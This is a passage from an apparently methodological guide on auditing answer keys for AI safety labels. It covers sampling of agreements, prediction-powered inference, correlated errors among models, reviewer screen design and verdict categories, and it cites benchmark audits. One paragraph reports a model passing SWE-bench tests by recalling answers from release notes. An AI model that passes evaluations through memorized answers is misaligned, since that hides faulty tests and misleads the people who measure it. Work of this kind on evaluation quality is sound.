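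The model's error rate is then between about 1.6 and 4.2 percent. This is a wide range, but it excludes the 1.40 percent estimated from the conflicts alone. All of the sampling uncertainty comes from the agreements, since the reviewers read every conflict.

If the reviewers find no errors in the 300, the estimate is zero, but there may still be shared errors outside the sample. When the true error rate is *s*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *s*)<sup>300</sup>. This chance is 5 percent when *s* is almost exactly 3/300, or 1 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate after *n* items with no errors is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 therefore still allows shared errors in about 1 percent of the 9,600, or 96, which is about as many as the example contains. About one in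 twenty samples from the example would be clean.

### How many agreements to read

The rule of three also gives the sample size: to rule out a shared-error rate of *s* or more, reviewers must read at least 3/*s* agreements and find no errors. Suppose the team must show that its model is wrong on fewer than 2 percent of items. The conflicts already contain 140 errors, so there must be fewer than 60 shared errors among the 9,600 agreements, a rate of 0.625 percent. To show this, reviewers must read 480 agreements and find no errors.

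Choosing a sample size on the assumption that reviewers will find no errors is risky, because a few errors can turn up even when the labels are good enough. If the true shared-error rate were only 0.1 percent, a sample of 480 would contain at least one error almost 40 percent of the time. The table gives the approximate sample size needed to rule out a given rate with 95 percent confidence, depending on how many errors the reviewers find.

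| Rate to rule out | No errors found | One error found | Three errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 | 390 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |

These numbers hardly depend on the total number of agreements, unless the sample is a large part of them. By the rule of three, ruling out ten or more shared errors in the 9,600 agreements would take about 3,000 readings. But that is nearly a third of the agreements, so about 2,500 readings are enough.

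The team should choose the sample size before it starts reading. If it keeps reading until the result looks good, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

A team that only needs to estimate the model's error rate, not meet a limit, can choose its sample size based on the margin of error it will accept. For a margin of half a percentage point either way, it would need to read about 1,200 agreements as well as all the conflicts.

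The best way to allocate a fixed number of readings depends on what the review is for. The table compares three ways to allocate 700 readings across the 10,000 decisions. The margin is the 95 percent margin of error for the model's error rate, calculated with the textbook formula.

| Items read | Key errors found (expected) | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 700 at random from all decisions | 25 | ±1.1 |
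| All 400 conflicts, 300 agreements | 263 | ±1.1 |
| 120 conflicts, 580 agreements | 84 | ±0.8 |

Reading every disagreement is by far the best way to correct the answer key, but it measures the model's error rate hardly better than reading a random sample of all cases, because most of the uncertainty is in the agreements. A team that only wants to measure the model should therefore read a random sample of the disagreements instead of all of them, and spend most of its time on agreements.

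The team can also divide the agreements into smaller strata and sample the riskier ones more heavily, such as those where the model's confidence is low or the content is in a language it handles badly. To estimate the total number of errors, the team multiplies the error rate in each stratum's sample by the stratum's size and adds the results. This works only if every agreement had a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the record of each verdict should include that chance. If the team samples nothing from a stratum, it has to leave that stratum out of the estimate or assume an error rate for it.

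### A cybersecurity audit that sampled its agreements

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) audits CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that test whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. Ding and Wu checked whether each task's description, patch and program versions all concerned the same flaw. A language model labelled every task twice, in separate rounds with the same prompt. The two labels matched on 1,400 tasks and differed on 107.

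At least two experts examined each of the 107 disagreements, and in four of them neither of the model's labels was right. Because one model can make the same mistake twice, Ding and Wu also drew a random sample of 90 from the 1,400 agreements, and two reviewers checked each sampled task without seeing its label. These agreements are between two runs of one model rather than between a model and a key, but the arithmetic is the same.

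| Label from both rounds | Tasks | Reviewed | Changed | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed version still has a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 | 12 |
| Description and patch point to another flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong patch | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The reviews changed 2 of the 90 labels, or 2.2 percent. The sample deliberately included more of the tasks labelled inconsistent, and both errors came from one of those groups. Weighting each group by its size lowers the estimate to about 12 wrong labels in 1,400, or 0.85 percent.

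Ding and Wu do not treat 0.85 percent as an upper bound, since reviewers read only 40 of the 1,134 tasks in the largest group, those labelled consistent. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 40 tasks still allows an error rate of 7.5 percent, which would be about 85 tasks with a problem that both rounds missed. Sampling the inconsistent labels more heavily helped find false alarms but left little evidence about misses. Ruling out a 1 percent error rate in the largest group would have meant reading about 300 tasks without finding an error, which is a lot of work for experts who must trace a flaw through source code each time.

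The sample also showed what kind of mistake the model made. In one of the two tasks, the model had judged the patch alone, although the delivered program already contained a later repair. In the other, it had counted a flaw in a function that the description did not cover. Ding and Wu concluded that the audit's criteria should require judging the program version that the benchmark delivers and should spell out the limits of each description. Such findings can be more useful than the estimate, because a repeated mistake may affect many items that nobody has read.

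### A programming audit that looked only at failures

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a one-sided audit. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model must fix a reported bug and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4 percent of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions because they were not written in a particular way.

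The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems, which means about 82 are faulty, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI reports no sample of the other 362, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. The selection favours tests that are too strict, since those produce failures. A test that accepts a wrong fix produces a pass, so its problem is likely to be among the 362.

A model can also pass an overly strict test because it has memorized the answer, which hides the fault in the test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. If o3 had also memorized answers to other faulty problems, it would have passed their tests, and the audit would have left those problems out.

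OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, so reviewing failures was a sensible choice. Reviewing a random sample of 60 of the other 362 problems would have helped estimate how many of those were faulty. If reviewers had found no faults in the sample, the upper limit would have been about 18. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it with a pipeline that looked for faults in models' attempts and failure traces.

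Other audits show how much items selected by failure can differ from the rest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that image-recognition models tend to get wrong, 42 to 48 percent of the five most accurate models' errors were on pictures with a wrong or questionable label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that 81 percent of the items its statistical method flagged had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3 percent of unflagged items. Unflagged items usually far outnumber flagged ones, so they can still include many of the bad items. If a method with those rates flagged one item in twenty, about 40 percent of the bad items would go unflagged.

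### Prediction-powered inference

Reading hundreds of agreements takes a lot of time, so teams may want a second model to do part of the work. If they simply count the errors it flags, its mistakes will distort the estimate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for those mistakes using people's verdicts on a small random sample.

Let *Z* be 1 if a reviewer finds that an agreement is a shared error and 0 if not, and let *g* be the second model's prediction of *Z*. People read *L* agreements, and the second model makes predictions for those and for the other *U*. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate of the shared-error rate is

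(λ/*U*) Σ<sub>unread</sub> *g* + (1/*L*) Σ<sub>read</sub> (*Z* − λ*g*).

The first part is the average prediction on the items that nobody read, multiplied by λ. The second part corrects this with the average difference between the verdict and the scaled prediction on the items that people read. If the model predicts too many errors, the excess appears in both parts and cancels on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any λ that the team fixes in advance, even if the model's predictions are poor. With λ at 0, the formula reduces to the plain sample average, *x*/*n*.

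Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 9,600 agreements and find 4 shared errors. The plain estimate is 1.33 percent, or 128 errors in total. The second model flagged 9 of the 300 items, or 3 percent, but only 186 of the 9,300 unread items, or 2 percent, so the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged items than the rest. With λ set to one third, the estimate is 0.02/3 + (4 − 9/3)/300 = 1 percent, or 96 errors. Setting λ to 1 would give only 32 errors. This estimate is also unbiased, but it varies more from sample to sample because it relies too heavily on a model whose flags are mostly false alarms.

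The saving depends on how closely the second model's predictions correlate with the human verdicts. If 3 of the 9 items it flags in the sample are among the 4 real errors, the correlation is about 0.5, and the second model is as useful as about 90 extra human readings, but the team still needs the human sample. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the first model and the key, it will flag none of the shared errors. A well-chosen λ then stays near zero, and the second model saves no readings.

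*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying this method to AI evaluation assumes that people choose items independently of earlier results. Verdicts on conflicts do not meet this assumption for the agreements, because differing labels are the reason reviewers read those items. A team should use only the random spot checks in the correction, or use a newer version of the method that allows for selective sampling.

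### How often models make the same mistakes

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that different language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They asked how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
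|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Later tests in other fields found similar patterns. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers questions about images, found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent when the researchers shuffled the items. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that two wrong models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions in that test, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent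 of them. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

The measured overlap is likely to be somewhat too high, because when the answer key is wrong and the models are right, the models all seem to make the same mistake. In the image test, all usable model answers agreed with each other and contradicted the key on 134 of 1,500 questions, and the key is probably wrong on some of those. The figures also do not apply to safe-or-unsafe labels, where two models that are both wrong always give the same wrong label. For those labels, the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong on the same item.

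Studies of models used as judges come closer to this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges and found all nine wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. For *k* judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

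*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when their vote was unanimous. Choosing judges from different model families or giving them different styles of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

On the same scale, the 96 shared errors in the 10,000-decision example correspond to a correlation of 0.31, given error rates of 2.36 and 3.56 percent. This is a little below the average for the panel of nine and above the 0.13 to 0.28 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found across subsets of its judges. The example is plausible for a key written by a language model. It may be too pessimistic for one written by people, since these studies did not compare models' mistakes with those of human annotators. Their judges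 also appear to have been wrong much more often than the model in the example, and the correlation could differ at low error rates.

Running the same model again is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered science questions 50 times each. In 77 percent of cases, at least four fifths of the answers were the same, and in 48 percent of those cases the majority answer was wrong. This shows that a model can give the same wrong answer on most runs. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, so the error rate is a poor estimate for a current moderation system.

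A second model that works differently from the first should help more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. They then measured how much more often than chance each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), the average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference.

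Choosing a dissimilar model might therefore cut this excess by about half. The comparison understates the remaining overlap, because its chance level already allows for misleading answers that attract most models. A second model is least likely to expose a shared error on items with such answers. A team can use a dissimilar model to choose extra agreements for people to read, but it should keep those separate from the random sample or weight them by their chance of selection.

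## What the reviewer sees, and when

In the 10,000-decision example, the 400 conflicts contain 260 key errors, but reviewers correct only the ones they recognize. How many they recognize depends partly on what information the screen shows beside the item and whether they have decided before they see that information.

### Four screens for one item

Take an invented post on an app for teenagers: "Jay held his breath for 94 seconds at the pool. Who can beat that?" The policy bans posts that encourage dangerous challenges. The key labels the post "allowed" and the model labels it "violation". A team could show it to a reviewer in four ways:

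- *Blind.* The reviewer sees the post and the policy, chooses a label and writes a reason. Software compares this label with the other two afterwards.
- *Both answers, unmarked.* The screen adds that one existing label is "allowed" and another is "violation", in random order, without showing which is the model's.
- *One marked answer.* The screen shows "Model: violation" and two buttons, confirm and reject.
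- *Decide, then reveal.* The reviewer records a label and a reason as in blind review. The screen then shows both existing labels, and the reviewer may change the answer.

| Screen | Time per item | What it catches | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | A full reading | Errors in either label, including shared ones | None from the labels, but the reviewer's own slips go unnoticed |
| Both answers, unmarked | A full reading or slightly less | Most errors on one side | The reviewer knows the item is in dispute and may not look beyond the two answers |
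| One marked answer | The shortest | 30 to 70 percent of errors in past coding studies | Towards the marked answer |
| Decide, then reveal | A full reading and a second look | What blind review catches, plus some slips | The second answer drifts towards the labels shown |

When there are only two possible labels, the unmarked pair shows a reviewer of the pool post only that the labels conflict. For an agreement, the pair would read "allowed, allowed", so the reviewer would know that both votes were for "allowed". This screen therefore suits only conflicts. With a dozen harm categories, the pair would save the reviewer some searching but might lead them to overlook a correct third category.

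### Dependent and independent verification

Statistical offices faced the same choice decades ago. When a census form gives an occupation as "brain surgeon", a clerk assigns it a code number, and a second clerk may check the result. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, distinguishes two kinds of check. In *dependent verification*, as on the screen with one marked answer, the checker sees the first coder's answer and changes it if it looks wrong. In *independent verification*, as in blind review, one or more other people code the same form without seeing that answer, and a rule such as a majority vote settles the result.

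Statistics Sweden, the national statistical office, often assumed as a rule of thumb that dependent verifiers leave half of the wrong codes unchanged. A study in 1967 measured this on forms from the 1965 census that had already been through dependent verification. Three especially skilled coders recoded the forms independently, and the study took their majority answer as correct. For one part of the sample, Lyberg gives these results:

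| Variable | Codes compared | Errors before checking | Errors after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household (one digit) | 1,147 | 19 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry (three digits) | 548 | 80 | 53 | 34% |

The 53 percent figure is based on only 19 errors. The study also counted a code as wrong even when one of the three skilled coders had chosen it, so it probably exaggerates how badly the verifiers did, as Lyberg notes. Still, the verifiers left most of the wrong industry codes in place.

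*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) describes a larger test at the US National Center for Health Statistics, where medical coders assign code numbers to the conditions on death certificates. For 8,973 certificates, one coder checked the original codes with those codes in view, and an expert coded the same certificates without seeing them. Harris and French treated the expert's codes as correct, after correcting for the expert's own apparent mistakes. By that standard, the original coders made 1,180 errors, or 4.27 percent.

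The dependent verifiers caught 811 of these errors and missed 369, or 31 percent. They also marked 357 correct codes as wrong, so nearly a third of the errors they reported were not errors. A team that compared only the totals would not notice these mistakes, because the verifiers reported 1,168 errors, a rate of 4.24 percent, and the actual number was 1,180.

Missing 31 percent was good compared with earlier studies, which had found miss rates from 30 to 70 percent. These verifiers knew that analysts would study their work, whereas in an ordinary year hardly anyone reviewed what dependent verifiers did, and the unit paid cash awards for volume. When the Center switched from dependent verification in 1973 to independent verification in 1974, with virtually the same staff and instructions, the measured error rate rose from 2.5 to 3.2 percent, probably because the new checks found a larger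 share of the coders' errors.

Suppose the reviewers of the 400 conflicts see the model's label marked, accept half of the wrong labels and never reject a right one. Then 70 of the model's 140 errors become gold labels, and its measured error rate is 0.70 percent instead of 1.40 percent. If the same reviewers see the key's label marked instead, 130 of the key's 260 errors remain as gold labels. The model then appears to have made 270 errors, a rate of 2.70 percent, which is almost four times the rate measured when its own label was marked.

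Showing reviewers the existing labels also distorts the spot checks. If reviewers miss 30 to 70 percent of wrong labels, the spot checks would lead to an estimate of 29 to 67 shared errors among the agreements, when there are actually 96. Reviewers may miss even more than that, because they have to contradict two matching labels.

A lenient check also makes any pass mark less strict. In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris describes one sampling plan for the Center. Under this plan, a batch with 14 percent wrong codes passes about 5 percent of the time if the checker catches every error in the sample. If the checker misses half of the errors, the batch passes 71 percent of the time.

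#### Routine items and judgement

Harris reports that dependent verification was more effective for routine entries such as sex, age and place of birth, while independent verification was much more accurate for medical coding, which takes extensive training. He gives no figures for the routine entries. Dependent verification probably works better for them because a checker can see at a glance whether "born in Ohio" has the right code. Someone who codes the entry again from scratch adds no useful judgement and may make a new mistake.

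Safety items often contain both factual questions and questions of judgement. The log usually shows whether an agent's command deletes files outside the project folder, so a reviewer could confirm or reject a suggested answer. Whether the post about Jay encourages a dangerous challenge is a judgement, and the reviewer should make it without seeing a suggested answer. A team can set up the screen to show suggested answers only for the factual questions, which saves time on the routine fields.

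#### What blind review costs

Dependent verification is quick and fairly cheap, but it still cost more than 20 percent as much as the original coding in the 1965 Swedish census, where verifiers checked some of the forms only by sample. Blind, independent verification takes about as much work per form as the original coding. Lyberg adds that it also gives slower feedback, so a coder whose work is getting worse may go unnoticed for longer.

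Offices reduced the work by bringing in a third coder only when the first two disagreed. Harris estimated that two coders would settle more than 93 percent of the Center's medical codes without a third. This change and smaller samples together cut the staff time spent measuring quality by 75 percent. A review of conflicts between the key and the model already works this way, with the reviewer as the third coder.

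### What happens when reviewers see both answers

Harris and French also tested something close to the unmarked pair. Their six experts coded some certificates blind and others with the codes of the original coder and one other coder in view. After correction for the experts' own mistakes, the original coders' error rate was 4.27 percent when the experts coded blind and 3.60 percent when they could see the two sets of codes. Seeing the codes seems to have made the experts miss about a sixth of the errors.

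Seeing other people's codes also prevented some slips. Harris and French judged that the experts had wrongly reported 303 errors when coding blind and 140 when they could see the codes. The real difference is probably smaller, because the study counted an expert as wrong when at least three of the four other coders agreed on a different code, and two of those four had written the codes the expert could see.

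Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to remove the pull of the model's preferred answer. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included plans by AI agents and conversations in which a model might be lying. In one condition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The screen shuffled the candidates and hid how confident the model was. Shi and colleagues then compared the majority answer of three raters with the answer Sonnet gave on its own:

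| Items | Raters correct without help | Raters correct with the candidate list |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

The raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items that Sonnet got right, but they corrected far fewer of its errors, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. When the model ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time in a set of tests for lying and 16 percent in a set of conversations about values. Shuffling the list therefore did not stop them from choosing the answer the model had ranked first, perhaps because the reasons given for it were more persuasive.

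The same thing happened with unsafe plans for agents. The raters misjudged 10.3 percent of the detailed unsafe plans without help and 18.8 percent with the list. Their accuracy on safe plans improved.

Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. All the candidates also came from one model, while in a conflict one label comes from a model and the other from a key that may have a different origin. A team that shows both labels should at least leave out the reasons behind them, because the reasons for one label are likely to be better argued than those for the other.

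The results also show why a separate human opinion is worth having. In this study, the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, while those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60. By the formula for equivalent independent judges, a person and a model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and the two models to 1.25. On 12.7 percent of all items, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong. The candidate list cut this share to about 7 percent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a smaller potential gain in other material, where people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items.

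### Adding labels, confidence, explanations or evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compares in detail what a model can give a reviewer besides its label. The team, at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes passages, reasons about each claim and labels a sentence accurate or inaccurate. Its confidence is the share of up to 50 sampled answers that agree with the majority. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters.

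The interesting cases are the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62 percent or lower. There the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, less often than people. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of about 72 raters different parts of the AI's output:

| What the screen added | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
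| Label only | Better than no help | No significant change |
| Label and confidence | Better than no help | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning and label | 86% | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, label and confidence | 84% | Worse than no help |
| Two full cases for opposite labels | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quoted evidence significantly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so raters could use them even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion. Explanations were the most helpful addition when the AI was right, but among the most harmful when it was wrong. Showing the confidence score did not protect raters from the AI's mistakes either, although the score was low for all of these sentences and fairly accurate.

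The screen with two opposing cases, which resembles a short debate, avoided the harm of a single explanation but also lost the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the two cases. For the post about Jay, a paragraph arguing "violation" beside another arguing "allowed" would therefore add reading time and give the reviewer little help.

The AI was wrong on 39.5 percent of these sentences, close to the model's 35 percent error rate on conflicts in the 10,000-decision example. Single reviewers as accurate as these raters would judge about 272 of the 400 conflicts correctly without help and about 296 with evidence, which would still leave more than 100 wrong verdicts. The raters were members of the public without special training in fact-checking, so policy specialists should do better. In a follow-up with the evidence screen, raters finished about 15 sentences an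 hour, a speed at which one reviewer would need about 27 hours for 400 conflicts.

When the model is usually right, as it is in 65 percent of the example's conflicts, showing its label could help reviewers more than it misleads them and so produce more correct verdicts. However, the remaining mistakes would mostly favour the model, so its measured error rate would be too low. This bias might be acceptable if a team only wants to clean a dataset, but not if it wants to evaluate the model.

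The benefit of evidence also faded with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with label and confidence now made raters less accurate than they were with no help. A team should therefore compare its review screen with blind review on a small batch from time to time.

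In a safety review, evidence means material the reviewer can check: the policy clause that might apply, earlier messages in the conversation, an agent's command log or a source for a factual claim. It does not include the model's explanation of why the item breaks the policy. If a model selects the evidence, the selection can still mislead by leaving things out, so the reviewer should be able to open the full conversation or log with one click.

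Breaking the question into parts does not solve the problem if the model answers the parts. Shi and colleagues had Gemini divide each task into smaller questions, answer the ones it was confident about and leave the rest to the rater. On a set of cultural knowledge questions, Gemini answered 96 percent of the parts, so the raters mostly checked its work. Across all the datasets, the raters' accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

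*First Impressions* (2026) showed people an AI summary and user reviews of products. The summary swayed their ratings more when it came before the user reviews than after them, while the user reviews had the same influence in either position. By analogy, the item and the policy should come first on the screen and anything written by a model last.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 experiment with experts who assessed tissue samples, measured how far they moved from their own estimates towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average shift was 0.51, and it was larger under time pressure. A daily quota may therefore do more damage on a screen with marked answers than on a blind one.

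Advice can also discourage reviewers from admitting that they cannot tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. If an item lacks context, a marked label could lead a reviewer to make a confident mistake when the right verdict is "not enough information".

### Deciding before the labels appear

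A screen that asks for a decision first tries to combine an independent judgement with the benefit of a second look. Psychologists call the general design a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used it as follows:

1. The participant reads the case.
2. The participant makes a prediction and rates their confidence from 1 to 7.
3. The screen shows the AI's prediction and explanation. The participant must pick out the features that the AI highlighted, which proves that they read it.
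4. The participant makes a final prediction and rates their confidence again.

The difference between the two predictions shows how much the advice changed the person's mind. A screen with one marked answer cannot measure this because it never records what the reviewer would have decided alone.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when reviewers see an AI's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's answers from the start, and the other recorded provisional answers first. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They also found the AI less useful. The two groups spent about the same time on the task, which surprised the researchers.

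The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who decided first passed up some good advice as well as some bad. The group that saw the AI's answers from the start became only slightly more accurate, because it also followed the AI's mistakes. The result on time is tentative because there were only 19 participants. The first pass was also quick because most of the 33 findings were absent from any one X-ray. For a moderation team, the second look will probably take some extra time.

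Recording a first answer does not protect the final one. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements about three defendants and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave a rating that fitted the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. The table shows how many people were right in that third case:

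| | Own judgement, AI rating not on screen | Answer with the wrong AI rating on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first, then saw the rating | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| Saw the rating first, then judged | 36.8% | 34.2% |

The people who judged first did much better than the other group until they saw the AI's wrong rating, after which their advantage was no longer statistically significant. The wrong rating mainly made people doubt what the statements plainly showed. Few in either group adopted it outright (10 of 74 and 15 of 76), so most of those who missed the right answer must have chosen "medium".

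When the AI was right, by contrast, people did better if they saw its ratings before judging. Of those who did, 63.2 percent judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of those who judged alone. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, Agudo and colleagues again found that people did worse when they saw wrong advice first.

The radiologists rarely revised their answers, but Agudo's participants, who were judging defendants, often did. Expertise may explain the difference, and so may the interface, because the radiologists' answers stood unless they changed them, while Agudo's participants had to respond to the AI's rating. In a safety review, the first answer should therefore stand by default, and changing it should require the reviewer to point to something they had overlooked, such as a clause or an earlier message. The system should save both answers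 and measure the model against the first, since only that one is independent of the labels.

A second look is most useful when the reviewer reports low confidence or when the blind answer contradicts both existing labels, since the reviewer may have misread the item. Taking a second look at every item is probably not worth the time.

### One queue or two

Even in a blind review, reviewers can infer something about the labels from the order of the queue. If they know they are reading the conflicts, they know that at least one label on each item is wrong. When they move on to the spot checks, they know that the two labels match and are nearly always right. They may then read the conflicts with suspicion and skim the spot checks. If they caught only half of the shared errors in the spot checks, the estimated number of shared errors among the 9,600 agreements would fall from 96 to 48.

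The evidence for this effect is indirect. The verifiers in Harris and French's study, who knew they were on a special project, marked 357 correct codes as wrong, while verifiers in earlier studies almost never did. The special project also differed from ordinary work in other ways, so the comparison shows only that expectations might matter a good deal.

Mixing the conflicts and spot checks removes the hint, but it delays corrections. Suppose a team plans to read 400 conflicts and 300 spot checks and has to stop after 350 items. If reviewers judge correctly and the conflicts are in random order, the results are:

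| Order | Conflicts read | Key errors found in them | Spot checks read |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conflicts first | 350 | 228 | 0 |
| One random mix | 200 | 130 | 150 |
| Early batches with 80 percent conflicts | 280 | 182 | 70 |

Reading all the conflicts first finds the most errors, but stopping early leaves no estimate at all of the errors that the model and the key share. The last row is a workable compromise:

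1. Draw the 300 spot checks at random from the agreements before the review starts, and put them in random order.
2. Make nine batches of 50 items. Each has the next 40 conflicts from the ranked list and the next 10 spot checks, shuffled together.
3. Make five more batches from the remaining 40 conflicts and 210 spot checks, with 8 conflicts and 42 spot checks in each.
4. Use the same blind screen for every item. Tell reviewers that the batches contain both kinds, but not in what proportion.
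5. Show the existing labels only after a whole batch is finished, so that reviewers do not learn the mix as they go.

This finds about 46 fewer key errors in the first 350 readings than reading all the conflicts first. If the ranking is good, the loss may be smaller or larger, depending on how many errors are near the top. Reviewers don't reach the lowest-ranked conflicts until the final batches. Showing the labels at the end of a batch also makes reviewers reread any item they reconsider. The 70 spot checks finished by the halfway point give only a rough estimate, since even if they find no errors, the error rate could still be about 4 percent.

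Reviewers still get a weaker hint, because they may notice that the later batches are easier. The team can check for this by comparing how often reviewers overturn agreements in the early and late batches. Both sets of spot checks come from the same random draw, so the rates should be similar. If reviewers overturn 6 of the first 90 and only 2 of the last 210, the mix has probably changed how they judge, and a second person should recheck both sets blind.

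Some errors are too urgent to hold for a balanced batch. If a live system is relying on a label that lets an agent delete customer data, the reviewer should check that label immediately. The team can put a few such cases in a separate urgent queue and accept that the reviewers will know why those cases were chosen.

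## Deciding who is right in a conflict

After a reviewer judges a conflict, the team has to turn that judgement into a verdict it can act on. In most conflicts, either the key or the model is wrong. The rest need other verdicts, because someone may have to rewrite the policy or find missing context before anyone can give the right label.

### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | What the team does |
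|---|---|---|
| Key wrong | The policy gives an answer, and only the model's label matches it | Corrects the key |
| Model wrong | The policy gives an answer, and only the key's label matches it | Keeps the key and logs the model's error |
| Both wrong | The right label is one that neither side gave | Corrects the key and logs the model's error |
| Policy unclear | Careful readers of the policy could defend either label | Sends the item to the policy's owner |
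| Not enough information | The answer depends on a fact that the item doesn't contain | Looks for the fact, or sets the item aside with a note of what is missing |

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives real examples of several of these. Berlin and Swanda wrote long definitions of three kinds of harmful content and gave them to both people and models. Their definition of non-violent crime includes piracy, yet three of four annotators did not flag the request "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", so a majority vote would have produced the wrong label. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly labelled a question about a slur in a song lyric as hateful content, although the definition excludes reports of hate speech. The definition had no rule for a request to argue that the death toll of the Armenian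 genocide was inflated.

A "both wrong" verdict is possible only if there are at least three labels. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses four for requests that come with a picture: allow, warn, review and refuse. A request to lift a load with a visibly frayed sling calls for "warn", so if the key has "allow" and the model gives "refuse", both are wrong. The "review" label is for missing information. For example, an assistant should not recommend a fire extinguisher if the writing on it is illegible in the picture and nobody can tell which fires it suits.

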